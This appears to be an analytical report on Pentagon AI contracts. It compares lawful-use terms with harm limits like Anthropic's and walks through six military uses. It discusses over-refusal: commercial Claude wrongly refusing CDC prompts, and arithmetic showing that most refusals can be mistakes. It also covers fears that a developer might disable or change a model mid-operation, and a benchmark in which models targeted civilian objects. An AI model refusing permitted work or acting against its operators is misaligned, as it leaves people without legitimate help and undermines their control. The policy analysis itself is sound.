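A person familiar with one of the contracts said that it called for human oversight of missions in which AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) did not name the company. Several of the companies have also said that the military will not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Such statements are weak evidence of what a contract contains. OpenAI, for example, states its red line on weapons publicly without a condition, but the clause in its contract has one.

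### Removing the cited law

A reader can test any of these clauses by leaving its wording intact, imagining that the laws and policies it cites no longer exist, and asking what the customer still may not do. Deleting the words that mention the law would turn OpenAI's weapons sentence into an unconditional ban on independently directing autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon never signed such a ban.

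If the rules were removed but the contract wording stayed the same, no law, regulation or policy would require human control, so the sentence on weapons would forbid nothing. The sentence on law enforcement would lose its effect in the same way. Anthropic's ban on the mass surveillance of Americans would be unaffected because it cites no law. The call for human oversight in the unnamed company's contract would still apply if the anonymous account is accurate and the wording is binding.

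The effect of OpenAI's March clause depends on whether "consistent with applicable laws" is a condition of its surveillance ban. If it is, repealing the surveillance statutes would also end the ban. If the ban stands by itself, the clause would still prohibit the Pentagon from deliberately tracking Americans, even with data it has bought.

The test can also be run with only the Pentagon's own policies removed, because the department can change those at will but cannot change laws, as Astral Codex Ten clarified in a later note. A clause that depends on an act of Congress passes this second test, but one that depends on a directive usually fails. It is unclear whether the reference to the January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 passes. If a court treated that edition as part of the contract, OpenAI could still insist on its testing requirements after the Pentagon had replaced it.

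## Who applies each standard once the model is in use

When a contract forbids some uses of an AI model, someone has to decide whether each request falls under the ban, often within seconds. Suppose an analyst at an American headquarters in Germany is studying a network that smuggles drone parts to an enemy. She has a year of location records, bought from a data broker, for 40,000 phones that passed near a warehouse in Rotterdam. About 900 of the phones are in New Jersey most nights. She wants an AI model on a classified network to identify which owners met each other and rank them by likely involvement in the smuggling.

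The lawful-use standard lets her make the request if American law allows a military unit to search those records, while Anthropic's ban rules it out if it amounts to mass surveillance of Americans. Mostly the same people decide whether the search is legal and whether it amounts to mass surveillance.

### From the analyst to the Justice Department

The analyst using the model is the first to judge whether a request meets the standard. If she sees nothing doubtful, she submits it and nobody else reviews it. Most requests to a general-purpose model are probably handled this way, because a headquarters that sent each one to a lawyer would gain little from having the model.

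If she has doubts, or if local procedures require it, she asks the unit's lawyer. In the American forces this is usually a judge advocate, an officer who advises the commander on the law. The commander decides whether to follow the advice. The judge advocate mostly applies rules that others have already interpreted. For records about Americans, the main rules are the procedures the Pentagon adopted under Executive Order 12333 with the attorney general's approval.

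A question the procedures don't answer can go to the Pentagon's general counsel, a political appointee who, as the department's chief legal officer, can decide its legal position. If agencies disagree, or the question is new and important, it may go to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, a small office that advises the president and the agencies on what the law allows.

The developer has no role in handling a request under the lawful-use standard, and has one under a harm limit only if the customer asks its opinion. Under both standards, the model handles the request last and either answers or refuses.

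### How the executive reaches and keeps a legal opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel normally works from a written request by an agency's senior lawyers. It asks that agency for its own analysis, collects the views of other agencies with an interest in the answer, and has a second senior lawyer check the draft. These steps test the argument, but everyone who takes part works for the executive branch, and no one represents the 900 phone owners in New Jersey.

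Agencies treat the finished opinion as binding unless the attorney general or the president overrules it. It stays in force until the office withdraws it, which may be many years later. It also protects the people who rely on it, since the Justice Department is very unlikely to prosecute an official for following the department's own advice. If the office approved searches like the analyst's, every unit with a lawful-use licence could run them.

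The office can change its opinion even when the law has not changed. In November 2001 it approved a secret programme in which the National Security Agency collected Americans' communications and records without warrants. Jack Goldsmith took over the office in 2003 and concluded that part of the programme had no sound legal basis. Senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign over it in March 2004, and President George W. Bush then changed the programme. If a company had supplied software for "any lawful use", the government would first have considered that part of the programme covered by the licence and later considered it excluded, although Congress had not amended the relevant statutes to forbid it.

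Dorsey and colleagues ask who determines what is "lawful" under the Pentagon's standard. They argue that the line between lawful and unlawful conduct becomes "entirely elastic" once the executive judges its own compliance and other states stay mostly silent. That is too strong, because Goldsmith's reading of the law constrained a president who wanted to continue the programme. But the correction depended on a new appointee willing to reopen the question, and the public did not hear of the programme until December 2005.

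### Why outsiders can rarely contest the opinion

A person who wants to challenge a secret search first has to show that it affected her. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists argued that a surveillance statute was unconstitutional because the government was probably intercepting their calls with foreign contacts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the plaintiffs could not show that interception was certainly impending. The phone owners in New Jersey would have the same difficulty, because they don't know that a broker sold their records, let alone that a model ranked them.

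Someone who gets past that obstacle may then face the state-secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Sometimes the case cannot continue without that evidence, and the court dismisses it without deciding whether the programme was legal.

Courts often decline to rule on attacks abroad. American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, and the owners sued, denying any link to terrorism. The D.C. Circuit held in 2010 that the case raised a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. Later that year a federal judge dismissed a suit by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom the government intended to kill. A drone strike killed al-Awlaki in September 2011. A redacted version of the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion approving such a strike became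 public only in June 2014.

Surveillance inside the country is somewhat easier to challenge, but a challenge may depend on a leak. From 2006 a secret court let the National Security Agency collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, under a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked an order that named a Verizon company. As a Verizon customer, the American Civil Liberties Union could then show that the programme affected it. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised the collection. Government lawyers and judges had treated the programme as lawful for nine years. During that time, a developer whose model processed the records under a lawful-use licence would have had no basis for objecting, even if it had correctly believed that the collection was unlawful.

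Anthropic's own lawsuits went much faster because it knew what the government had done to it and could show that it was losing money. The government also filed its whole record on the public docket, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined the government's reasons in detail. Courts still differ in how readily they question the Pentagon's decisions in wartime. The D.C. Circuit refused in April 2026 to suspend one of the designations, weighing a company's financial loss against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If a court hesitates to supervise the purchase of a model, it will probably hesitate more to supervise the choice of targets.

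### Checks inside the government

Because courts see so few of these decisions, much depends on the officials who do. Judge advocates are the closest to the analyst. A federal statute forbids anyone in the Pentagon to interfere with the independent legal advice they give commanders, but it does not require commanders to accept that advice, nor does it protect the senior lawyers' jobs. Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders.

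The Pentagon's inspector general investigates wrongdoing and waste in the department and can look at classified programmes. The secretary can block an investigation that touches on matters such as operational plans or intelligence, but must give Congress his reasons. President Trump dismissed the inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The office still issues findings critical of the department, including one that Hegseth's cuts to civilian-protection staff may have broken the law.

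Congress has a statutory right to some of the legal reasoning. The executive must keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities and provide the legal basis for them, and it must notify the armed services committees within 48 hours of certain lethal operations outside declared war zones. Members who think the reasoning is wrong can question officials, withhold funding or change the law. However, they generally cannot publish a classified opinion, and they may be notified of a strike too late to prevent it.

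These checks are real, and a developer's lawyers have nothing comparable, but the checks mostly test whether officials obeyed the law. If the analyst's search is lawful and breaks only the developer's usage policy, a judge advocate may have no reason to stop it. The inspector general could investigate whether the department keeps its contracts, but a disputed phrase in a software licence would probably not be a priority.

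### The customer applies the developer's words too

Anthropic was in no position to decide what its own harm limit meant in practice because, as the district court found, it could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor alter a model already in use. The analyst therefore has to interpret Anthropic's wording herself when she decides whether 900 people out of 40,000 make her search "mass surveillance of Americans".

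An analyst on a platform run by Palantir may also have little guidance on the limits. Amodei sent his detailed explanation of them to Emil Michael, the under secretary. The analyst would more likely see a short list of prohibited uses, if she saw the terms at all, and several important words in such lists are vague. The unit's lawyer could telephone Anthropic, which had clearance for top secret work, but he would still need the Pentagon's permission to discuss this operation.

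The customer's reading still has less authority over a usage policy than over the law. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion settles what a statute means for the whole executive branch, but no government office has that power over what a private company meant by "mass". Anthropic can dispute the customer's reading only if it learns of the search. In a contract dispute, a judge would read the phrase afresh. Anthropic could testify about its purpose, but courts sometimes resolve an ambiguity against the party that wrote the words, which here is Anthropic.

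In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable a model or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if the company thought its limits had been crossed. To do that, Anthropic would have needed to see how the model was being used and to have access to it. By the time the district court ruled in August, the government no longer claimed to have evidence that Anthropic could disrupt a model in use. It argued instead that a future model might contain hidden changes, though it accepted that the Pentagon controls when any new model goes into service. The D.C. Circuit's majority still took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

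A model's training can make it stop helping without anyone at the company acting, which is a different risk from a supplier watching an operation and intervening. The same arrangement prevented Anthropic from interfering with operations and from enforcing its ban.

Other arrangements let the developer see more. If OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff work as the company describes, someone outside the chain of command might notice the analyst's request, but the published contract terms give that person no right to block it.

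### The alleged telephone exception

The Pentagon's main evidence that Anthropic wanted to judge individual uses was Michael's claim that officials would have to call the company for an exception to one of its bans. His memorandum described only an approval role that would bring significant operational risk. He first connected that role with the call in a declaration to the court three weeks later.

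Anthropic said publicly that it had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The district court described the same conversation as Anthropic offering to allow exceptions.

Both sides could be accurately describing the same offer. If sixty drones attacked an American base at night, the officer on duty might want a model to run the base's guns without a person approving each shot. If the ban covered this use and had no exceptions, the officer couldn't use the model this way. A telephone number to call for an exception would give the officer a chance of approval, so Anthropic could reasonably see it as a concession. But the drones would arrive in two minutes, too soon to get a decision from a company in San Francisco, so Michael could reasonably see the number as a demand that officers ask a supplier's permission to defend themselves.

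However, the guns would work without the call unless the model itself refused, because Anthropic could neither see the use nor stop it. The officer would be breaking the contract, but the company might never find out. Michael's memorandum does not clearly distinguish between needing Anthropic's permission and needing its help. His complaint still has some merit, because a military should not have to rely on its officers' willingness to break its contracts.

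The parties could have avoided the problem by agreeing on exceptions in advance. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require senior review for supervised systems that defend occupied bases, and a usage policy could copy that exemption. It could also let an officer use the model in an emergency and report it within a day. The developer would then judge the emergency use too late to affect the battle, though its judgement could still affect the contract.

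### The question about an overseas operation

In the other incident, the Anthropic executive asked a contractor a question that press reports connected with the capture of Nicolás Maduro. In his memorandum, Michael presented the question as the last step in a growing risk, because it came "during a time of active military operations".

The district court found much less in the record, which does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality or morality of the use, or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use.

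In his memorandum, Michael calls the use "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's terms with the prime contractor. The Pentagon had therefore applied the developer's policy on its own, and Amodei told officials that the company did not object to the result. This is one case, and probably an easy one, since neither of Anthropic's two bans seems to have been at issue. But it shows that leaving the interpretation to the customer does not always cause a dispute.

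The Pentagon's reaction is more troubling for harm limits than the incident was. Anthropic could check compliance only through the newspapers and its business partners. A defence official has some reason to be uneasy when a supplier asks about a secret operation, since rifle makers do not ask how the army uses their rifles. But if the Pentagon treats a question to a partner as evidence of hostility, a prudent supplier will stop asking, and compliance with its usage policy will then depend entirely on the customer's honesty.

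The district court held that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on terms. The D.C. Circuit's majority, ruling under a different statute, gave more weight to the Pentagon's reading of the contract. It thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions "that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary" (quoted in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On that wording, a supplier could present a risk by building a model around its own interpretation of an agreement.

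### The model as judge

The model is the only judge certain to receive every request, but it often has too little information to judge them well. It has only the prompt, its training and any documents or tools the user has given it. The analyst's request would read the same whether or not she had a court order or a lawyer's approval. She could claim to have approval, and the model would usually have no way to check.

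In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out that it is rarely possible to judge whether using a military system is permissible from the system alone. The context and the limits on its use usually matter far more. Their point is about whole systems, but it applies even more strongly to a single prompt. A request for a school's coordinates could come from someone planning a strike or from someone adding the school to a list of protected sites.

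Drinkall's 2025 benchmark tested a different kind of judgement, namely what models do when they choose the targets themselves. Each model acted for a country in a simulated crisis, received a new prompt for each day of the conflict, and chose from a catalogue of actions. A separate model described how the world responded. Drinkall compared three models on four measures:

- the rate at which a model targeted civilian objects
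- the rate at which it targeted dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces
- the average civilian harm it accepted, scored by a simulated casualty value
- the highest such value in a simulation

The first measure comes closest to testing legality, because the rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilian objects. All three models broke that rule. The dual-use rate measures legal risk rather than violations, since a power station that supplies a radar network may be a lawful target. Llama 3.1's casualty score averaged 28.4 and Gemini 2.5's averaged 17.6, but the law sets no number at which civilian harm becomes excessive, and Drinkall did not claim to compare the models with objectively correct decisions.

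Some of the rise in casualty scores between early and late turns could be defensible if later attacks offered a greater military advantage. The rise is still worrying in a model that is supposed to apply a steady standard, because a single-question test would miss it. The Pentagon's evaluations use prompts that imitate real work, and they would have to imitate a long campaign to detect this kind of change.

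The benchmark is weak evidence about how often a model would refuse an unlawful request. Meta had already replaced Llama 3.1 when the study appeared, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced the other two models tested. If Drinkall divided the 90 simulations equally, each model had 30, which is enough to reveal frequent errors but not an error that happens once in a thousand decisions. The models were also playing governments, and a model that orders a strike on a hospital in that role might still refuse to help a user with one, or correctly explain that it would be illegal.

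In 2025, commercial Claude mistakenly refused legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the district court, nothing in the record indicates that the agency thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. The court gives no refusal rate, so the incident shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Anthropic also told the court that, apart from the argument over usage restrictions, it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. That is the company's own testimony, though the government did not rebut it.

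Even a low rate of mistaken refusals can mean that most refusals are mistakes, because forbidden requests are presumably rare. Suppose the staff of a headquarters send a model 10,000 requests a day, ten of which break the developer's ban. The model refuses nine of those ten, but it also wrongly refuses one in every hundred permitted requests. About 100 of its roughly 109 refusals a day are then mistakes. To cut the mistakes to nine a day, so that half of all refusals were correct, the model would have to refuse only about one permitted request in 1,100.

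In this invented example, both sides can describe the same model fairly. The developer sees that it stops nine in ten forbidden requests, while the staff see that more than nine in ten of its refusals are wrong. The staff will soon stop treating a refusal as a warning. A model that asked the analyst for her legal authority and sent doubtful requests to the unit's lawyer would waste less of her time than one that refused. It would also leave a record for an inspector general, but the customer would still make the decision, so the developer would not have a veto.

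Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, among the common objections to using AI to support decisions. They also warn that how a system frames options can weaken a person's own consideration of them. Dorsey and colleagues cite a decade of research suggesting that people exercise less moral agency when AI is treated as the authority. They conclude that language models should be kept well away from targeting decisions for the foreseeable future.

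The analyst in Germany might make a similar mistake. She knows the model sometimes refuses improper requests, so when it produces a ranked list of phone owners in New Jersey, she may assume the search was acceptable. But the model has not checked the search against the Fourth Amendment or Anthropic's contract. If the unit's lawyer also assumes the vendor's safeguards would have caught a problem, nobody has judged the request under either standard.

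### What each standard leaves to the customer

The table shows how the lawful-use standard and a harm limit like Anthropic's apply to the analyst's search when the developer cannot see prompts or intervene.

| Question for the customer | Lawful-use standard | Harm limit enforced only by contract |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule forbid this search? | The analyst and, if she asks, government lawyers decide what the law allows | The same people decide what the developer's words mean |
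| Who has to approve it first? | Whoever the law and the Pentagon's procedures name | The same officials; the developer only if the customer wants an exception |
| Whose reading settles a doubt inside the government? | The general counsel's, or the Office of Legal Counsel's if it gives an opinion | In practice the general counsel's, though it does not bind the developer |
| Can the customer make an exception? | To its own policies, but not to a statute or the Constitution | Only with the developer's consent, though it can break the ban undetected |
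| Who outside the executive learns of the search? | Congressional committees, where a statute requires it | The same committees; the developer only if someone tells it |
| What if the model refuses? | Officials decide whether the search was lawful and whether to complain to the supplier | Officials decide whether the refusal matches the ban or is a mistake |
| What if the model answers? | Officials still have to check that the search is lawful | Officials have to check both the law and the ban |

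## Six military uses judged by each standard

Each of the six uses below is judged by the lawful-use standard and by two harm limits. The narrow limit, close to Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, bans fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The broad limit, a stricter version of Google's 2018 pledge, bans any contribution to injuring people. If a harm limit allows a use, the developer has no objection of its own, though the law may still forbid it. The customer in every case is the American military.

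### Twenty seconds a target

A model reads intercepted messages, drone footage and old intelligence reports, and ranks the people and buildings most likely to be military targets. An officer spends 20 seconds approving or rejecting each entry, so she reviews 1,440 in an eight-hour shift.

The law sets no minimum time for her decision. It requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, so the legality of an attack depends mainly on what people checked before the entry reached her. If analysts have already confirmed the entry from two independent sources, she is using her 20 seconds to look for obvious mistakes. If nobody has, she has only those 20 seconds to judge whether a stranger is a fighter. What is feasible also depends on urgency. A 20-second check may be all that is feasible for a rocket launcher that will drive away in three minutes, but more is feasible for a man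 who sleeps in the same house every night. The lawful-use standard permits some of these attacks and forbids others, and only the headquarters knows enough to tell which are lawful.

The narrow limit allows the list in all these situations. The weapon is not fully autonomous because the officer decides on every attack, even if she does so in two seconds. The broad limit forbids the list because each entry helps someone kill.

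Critics of military AI are concerned with its use in targeting at least as often as with robots. Bechrakis writes in *Code of War* that AI systems in Gaza have reportedly produced large numbers of targets, and that American and Israeli forces used AI against Iran to cut the time between intelligence and strike from days to hours. Dorsey and colleagues complain that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued mostly about reliability, which drew attention away from whether AI should help choose human targets at all.

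The faster the officer works, the more wrong targets she is likely to approve. Suppose 5 percent of the entries on the list are mistakes and she catches half of them. She would then approve about 36 wrong targets in one shift. If she took ten minutes over each entry, she would review only 48 in a shift, with two or three mistakes among them, and would probably catch more than half. The narrow limit treats both methods alike. A commander could reply that the slower method also leaves more than 1,300 genuine targets unapproved, some of which may be about to fire.

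### A drone that loses its radio link

A pilot sends a drone to attack enemy vehicles and approves each target by radio. The enemy jams the link, and software on the drone starts to select and attack vehicles by itself.

Astral Codex Ten knows of no act of Congress specifically on autonomous weapons, so under the lawful-use standard the drone must satisfy only the general law on the use of force. Whether it does depends largely on where it is when the link fails. Suppose the software recognises nearly every military vehicle but mistakes two in every hundred civilian vehicles for military ones. On a track at the front with 50 armoured vehicles and one van, it will almost certainly attack only the armoured vehicles. On a motorway with five military lorries and 1,000 cars, it will mark about 25 vehicles for attack, 20 of them civilian. A commander who sent the drone to the motorway would very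 probably be making an indiscriminate attack, even though using the same software at the front would be lawful.

Directive 3000.09 would also require the drone to break off if it could not finish within the time and area its commander intended, since it cannot ask for instructions without a link. But the directive is department policy, which the word "lawful" probably does not cover.

Under the narrow limit, whether the drone is allowed depends on when the pilot chose the target. If he picked out a particular lorry before the jamming began and the drone only finishes that attack, a person selected the target. If the drone then finds another lorry, it has become a fully autonomous weapon. The same drone can therefore start a flight within the developer's terms and end it outside them, with the enemy's jamming determining when that happens. To respect the ban, a customer would have to disable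 the autonomous mode before take-off, and would then lose the use of the drone whenever the enemy jammed it.

The broad limit forbids the drone with or without a link, provided that the vehicles have people in them.

### An automatic interceptor

A battery at an American base tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires at them without waiting for approval. An operator watches and can stop it, but may have only seconds to do so.

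A missile in flight is a lawful target. The legal risks are misidentification and falling debris. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The same mistake could have brought down an airliner. The lawful-use standard therefore permits the interceptor if good evidence shows that it can distinguish missiles from aircraft in the area where it will operate.

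The narrow limit bans fully autonomous weapons, which would include this battery because it selects and attacks targets without further human action, unless the operator's power to interrupt it counts as human control. Few people would want to ban such a defence. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten calls some missile defences for Navy ships "clearly appropriate" today, even though its writers think American rules on autonomous weapons are far too weak. Read literally, the ban may hinder a navy little for now, because conventional software has run such guns for decades and a language model would probably be slower and less predictable. It would hinder a navy more if language models became the best means of telling warheads from decoys. A developer could avoid the problem by exempting weapons that attack only incoming missiles.

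If the broad limit bans any contribution to injuring people, it allows the interceptor over open sea, where it destroys a machine and injures nobody. It forbids an interception over a town if falling debris injures one person, even if the interception saves 30 people from the missile. Developers often write the ban more broadly. Anthropic's commercial policy forbids software for fire control and engagement, which rules out the battery even at sea. Both wordings forbid using the battery against a crewed bomber.

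### Design help for a lawful munition

An engineer at a defence contractor asks a model to check her calculations for a conventional artillery shell and draft a test plan. The law of armed conflict does not forbid designing a lawful weapon, and the government will review the shell before anyone fires it, so the lawful-use standard permits the help.

However, the answer can depend on the customer. More than 100 states, including Britain, have joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, but the United States has not. If the shell scattered small bombs over a wide area, the same lawful-use clause could permit the design work for the American army and forbid it for the British.

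The narrow limit allows the work as long as the shell does not choose its own targets. If the shell had a sensor that searched for vehicles after firing, the model would be helping to build an autonomous weapon, and the parties would have to decide whether the ban covers design as well as use.

The reach of the broad limit depends on how remote a contribution can be and still count. Lawyers have faced a similar problem in deciding which civilians an enemy may attack. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* recalls that experts convened by the ICRC agreed that a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities. A civilian who drives it from a factory to a port is not, and neither is the factory worker, who only builds up an army's capacity to do harm. A developer that applied this distinction would help to design a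 shell but would refuse to help aim it.

The stricter standard need not adopt this line, which protects workers from attack but does not excuse them from responsibility for what they make. A ban on any contribution plainly covers the shell's design, but without some stopping point it would also cover the factory's payroll. The stopping points that developers choose can look odd. Bechrakis describes OpenAI's policy after its 2024 change as permitting logistics while banning weapons development. Routing shells to a gun is logistics, yet it is much closer to the injury than an engineer's calculations are.

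### A strike on suspected smugglers

On 2 September 2025 the American military destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs, killing 11 people. *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) reports at least 249 people killed and 81 vessels destroyed in the campaign by 1 December 2026. Suppose a model helped pick out the boats by comparing radar tracks and intercepted calls with known smuggling routes, and an officer ordered each strike.

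*Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over the government's secret legal memorandum, recounts how the campaign began. On 25 July 2025 Trump authorised military force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on suspected drug boats, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued its memorandum on 5 September, three days after the first strike.

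The government maintains that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels and is acting in self-defence. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report published for the American Society of International Law, records officials' arguments for this position. They told Congress that the conflict results from the cumulative effect of the cartels' hostile acts. At the UN Security Council, the American delegate described the cartels as well organised, with "extensive paramilitary capabilities". Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued on practical grounds that intercepting drug boats, as the United States had long done, had not worked.

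According to The Intercept (2025), the memorandum itself concentrates on the cargo, treating the drugs as lawful military targets because selling them pays for the cartels' side of the conflict. This argument has some basis in American doctrine. The United States has long held that an army may attack certain "war-sustaining" objects, chiefly those that earn the enemy money. The Pentagon's manual gives as examples the cotton that Union forces destroyed in the American Civil War and the narcotics that coalition forces destroyed to weaken the finances of the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Most states reject the doctrine. Still, if the United States were at war with a cartel, its lawyers could make a respectable case for destroying a shipment of cocaine.

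Showing that there is a war is much harder. An armed conflict with a non-state group requires an organised armed group and violence of some intensity, and the Pentagon's manual uses the same criteria. Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear* argues that the campaign meets neither test, since only the United States has used military means against the other side. An American intelligence assessment of April 2025 described Tren de Aragua, one of the designated groups, as decentralised, with loosely organised cells. The New York Times, quoted in Goddard's *Memo Blessing Boat Strikes Relies on Trump’s Claims* (2025), reported that the memorandum's premise of an armed conflict relies heavily on the White House's own assertions.

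If there is no armed conflict, human rights law applies, and it permits intentional killing only to stop an imminent threat to life. The US Navy's legal handbook likewise allows lethal force in counter-drug operations only in self-defence. A crew carrying cocaine to a distant buyer does not pose an imminent threat to anyone's life.

Even an armed conflict would not by itself make the crews lawful targets. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and if driving ammunition from a factory to a port is too indirect to count, carrying cocaine is even more so. In its memorandum on the capture of Maduro, the Office of Legal Counsel claimed that civilians who assist in war-sustaining activities are direct participants. Just Security found that the memorandum cited no authority for this, and pointed out that US forces fighting the Islamic State dropped leaflets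 telling oil-tanker drivers to leave their trucks before the bombing. The law would not have required a warning if the drivers themselves had been lawful targets. If only the cargo is a target, a commander has to weigh the deaths of the civilian crew against the value of destroying the drugs.

On the public record, the critics have a much stronger argument, especially about whether an armed conflict exists. The administration also told Congress that the strikes were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, the statute that limits how long a president may fight without congressional approval. That makes its claim of an armed conflict more awkward but does not strictly contradict it, because "hostilities" can have different meanings in different laws.

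A developer could not check the government's reasoning, because the memorandum is still secret. Engelmayer held in September 2026 that the government had adopted it as its "working law" on the strikes, which defeated two claims of privilege. In early December he was still considering a third, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. His case concerns disclosure and will not decide whether the strikes are legal. The Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether the military followed its targeting procedures, but CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people* reports that this review will not address legality either. Two other lawsuits might address it. Ecuadorian fishermen who survived a strike brought one, and the families of two Trinidadians killed in a strike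 brought the other, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*.

The lawful-use standard therefore cannot be applied until someone decides whether there is an armed conflict and, if so, whether the crew or the cargo is a lawful target. The Pentagon has decided that the strikes are lawful, so in practice it would keep using the model under this standard. The narrow limit allows the use because an officer orders each strike and the boats are outside the United States. The broad limit forbids it because the strikes kill people, which neither side disputes.

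### Purchased location data on millions of residents

A military counterintelligence unit buys a year of phone-location records covering two million residents of an American city and asks a model to flag everyone whose movements suggest meetings with foreign agents. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each resident would need about 185 years of full-time work. Until recently, the amount of work required protected most people from this kind of search, whether or not the law prohibited it.

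The purchase falls into a gap in federal statutes. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but a broker that gathers locations from weather and shopping apps is usually neither. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act governs wiretaps and some other collection methods, but not ordinary purchases. In 2024 Congress barred data brokers from selling Americans' precise locations to foreign adversaries such as China. The House also passed a bill that year to stop federal agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate did not pass it.

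Campaigners are still asking Congress to act. In its appeal *Tell Congress*, the watchdog group POGO accuses law enforcement of bypassing the Fourth Amendment by buying data. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, wants Congress to make federal law enforcement disclose what data it buys and how it uses it.

Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia ban the sale of precise location data, according to KFF Health News' *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too*, while California's governor vetoed a similar bill in September 2026. These laws restrict sellers, and it is uncertain whether a federal agency would act unlawfully by using records sold in breach of them. In May the Federal Trade Commission restricted one broker, Kochava, and its subsidiary from selling sensitive location data without consent, after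 alleging that they had sold data from hundreds of millions of devices. IBTimes UK's *Data Brokers Can Now Track You to an Abortion Clinic* notes that the restrictions do not apply to the rest of the industry.

Constitutional law is becoming less favorable to the unit. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, in which police investigating a robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones near a credit union. Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment* explains that the Court treated even a short period of location history as protected, and did not accept that phone users had given up that protection by sharing the data with Google. Legal 500's *When Does Smart Policing Become A Fourth Amendment Search?* (2026) reports that the Court sent the case back without deciding whether the warrant was valid.

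In October 2026, a lower federal court in Oklahoma applied this reasoning to a database that an officer could search directly. It held in *United States v. Kyle* that the officer needed a warrant to look up a month of a car's movements in licence-plate records. Mondaq's *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated The Fourth Amendment* cautions that nearly every other court to consider such systems has disagreed.

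The government can still argue that buying records differs from demanding them. The police in *Chatrie* used a warrant to get data from Google, whereas a broker sells to any willing customer, so the unit learns nothing that an advertiser could not. But the residents have the same interest in keeping their movements private in both cases, and *Chatrie* weakens the idea that they gave it up when they installed an app. In early 2026, Astral Codex Ten called bulk analysis of purchased data legal, with an exception for certain phone-location records. That exception is probably wider now. Until a court rules on a purchase, the lawful-use standard gives no settled answer.

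The narrow limit forbids the search because the model examines the records of two million people inside the country. Astral Codex Ten points out that officials use "mass domestic surveillance" only for searching a database en masse, and call creating the database "gathering". The unit is asking for such a search, so its request would be mass surveillance even by the officials' definition.

The broad limit allows the search. Flagging a resident does not injure her, unless "injury" includes the loss of privacy or the unit passes her location to someone who intends to use force.

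### The verdicts compared

| Use | Main law | Lawful use | Narrow limit | Broad limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target list, 20 seconds each | Distinction; feasible precautions | Depends on what people checked before the officer's decision | Allows: she approves each attack | Forbids: the list helps to kill |
| Drone without a link | Distinction; ban on indiscriminate attacks | Depends on how many civilian vehicles are nearby | Forbids, unless a person chose the vehicle before the link failed | Forbids if the vehicles have crews |
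| Missile interceptor | Distinction; precautions against debris | Permits if it reliably tells missiles from aircraft | Forbids if read literally; allows if supervision counts as control or the ban covers only lethal weapons | Allows if nobody is hurt; forbids if written as a ban on weapons work |
| Munition design | Weapons review; treaty bans | Permits if the customer may lawfully use the munition | Allows, unless the munition selects its own targets | Forbids, unless only direct contributions count |
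| Boat strike | Test for armed conflict; human rights law | No answer until someone decides whether there is an armed conflict and who or what is a lawful target | Allows: an officer orders the strike abroad | Forbids: people die |
| Purchased location data | Fourth Amendment; privacy statutes | No settled answer until a court rules on purchases | Forbids: the model examines millions of residents | Allows, if injury means bodily harm |

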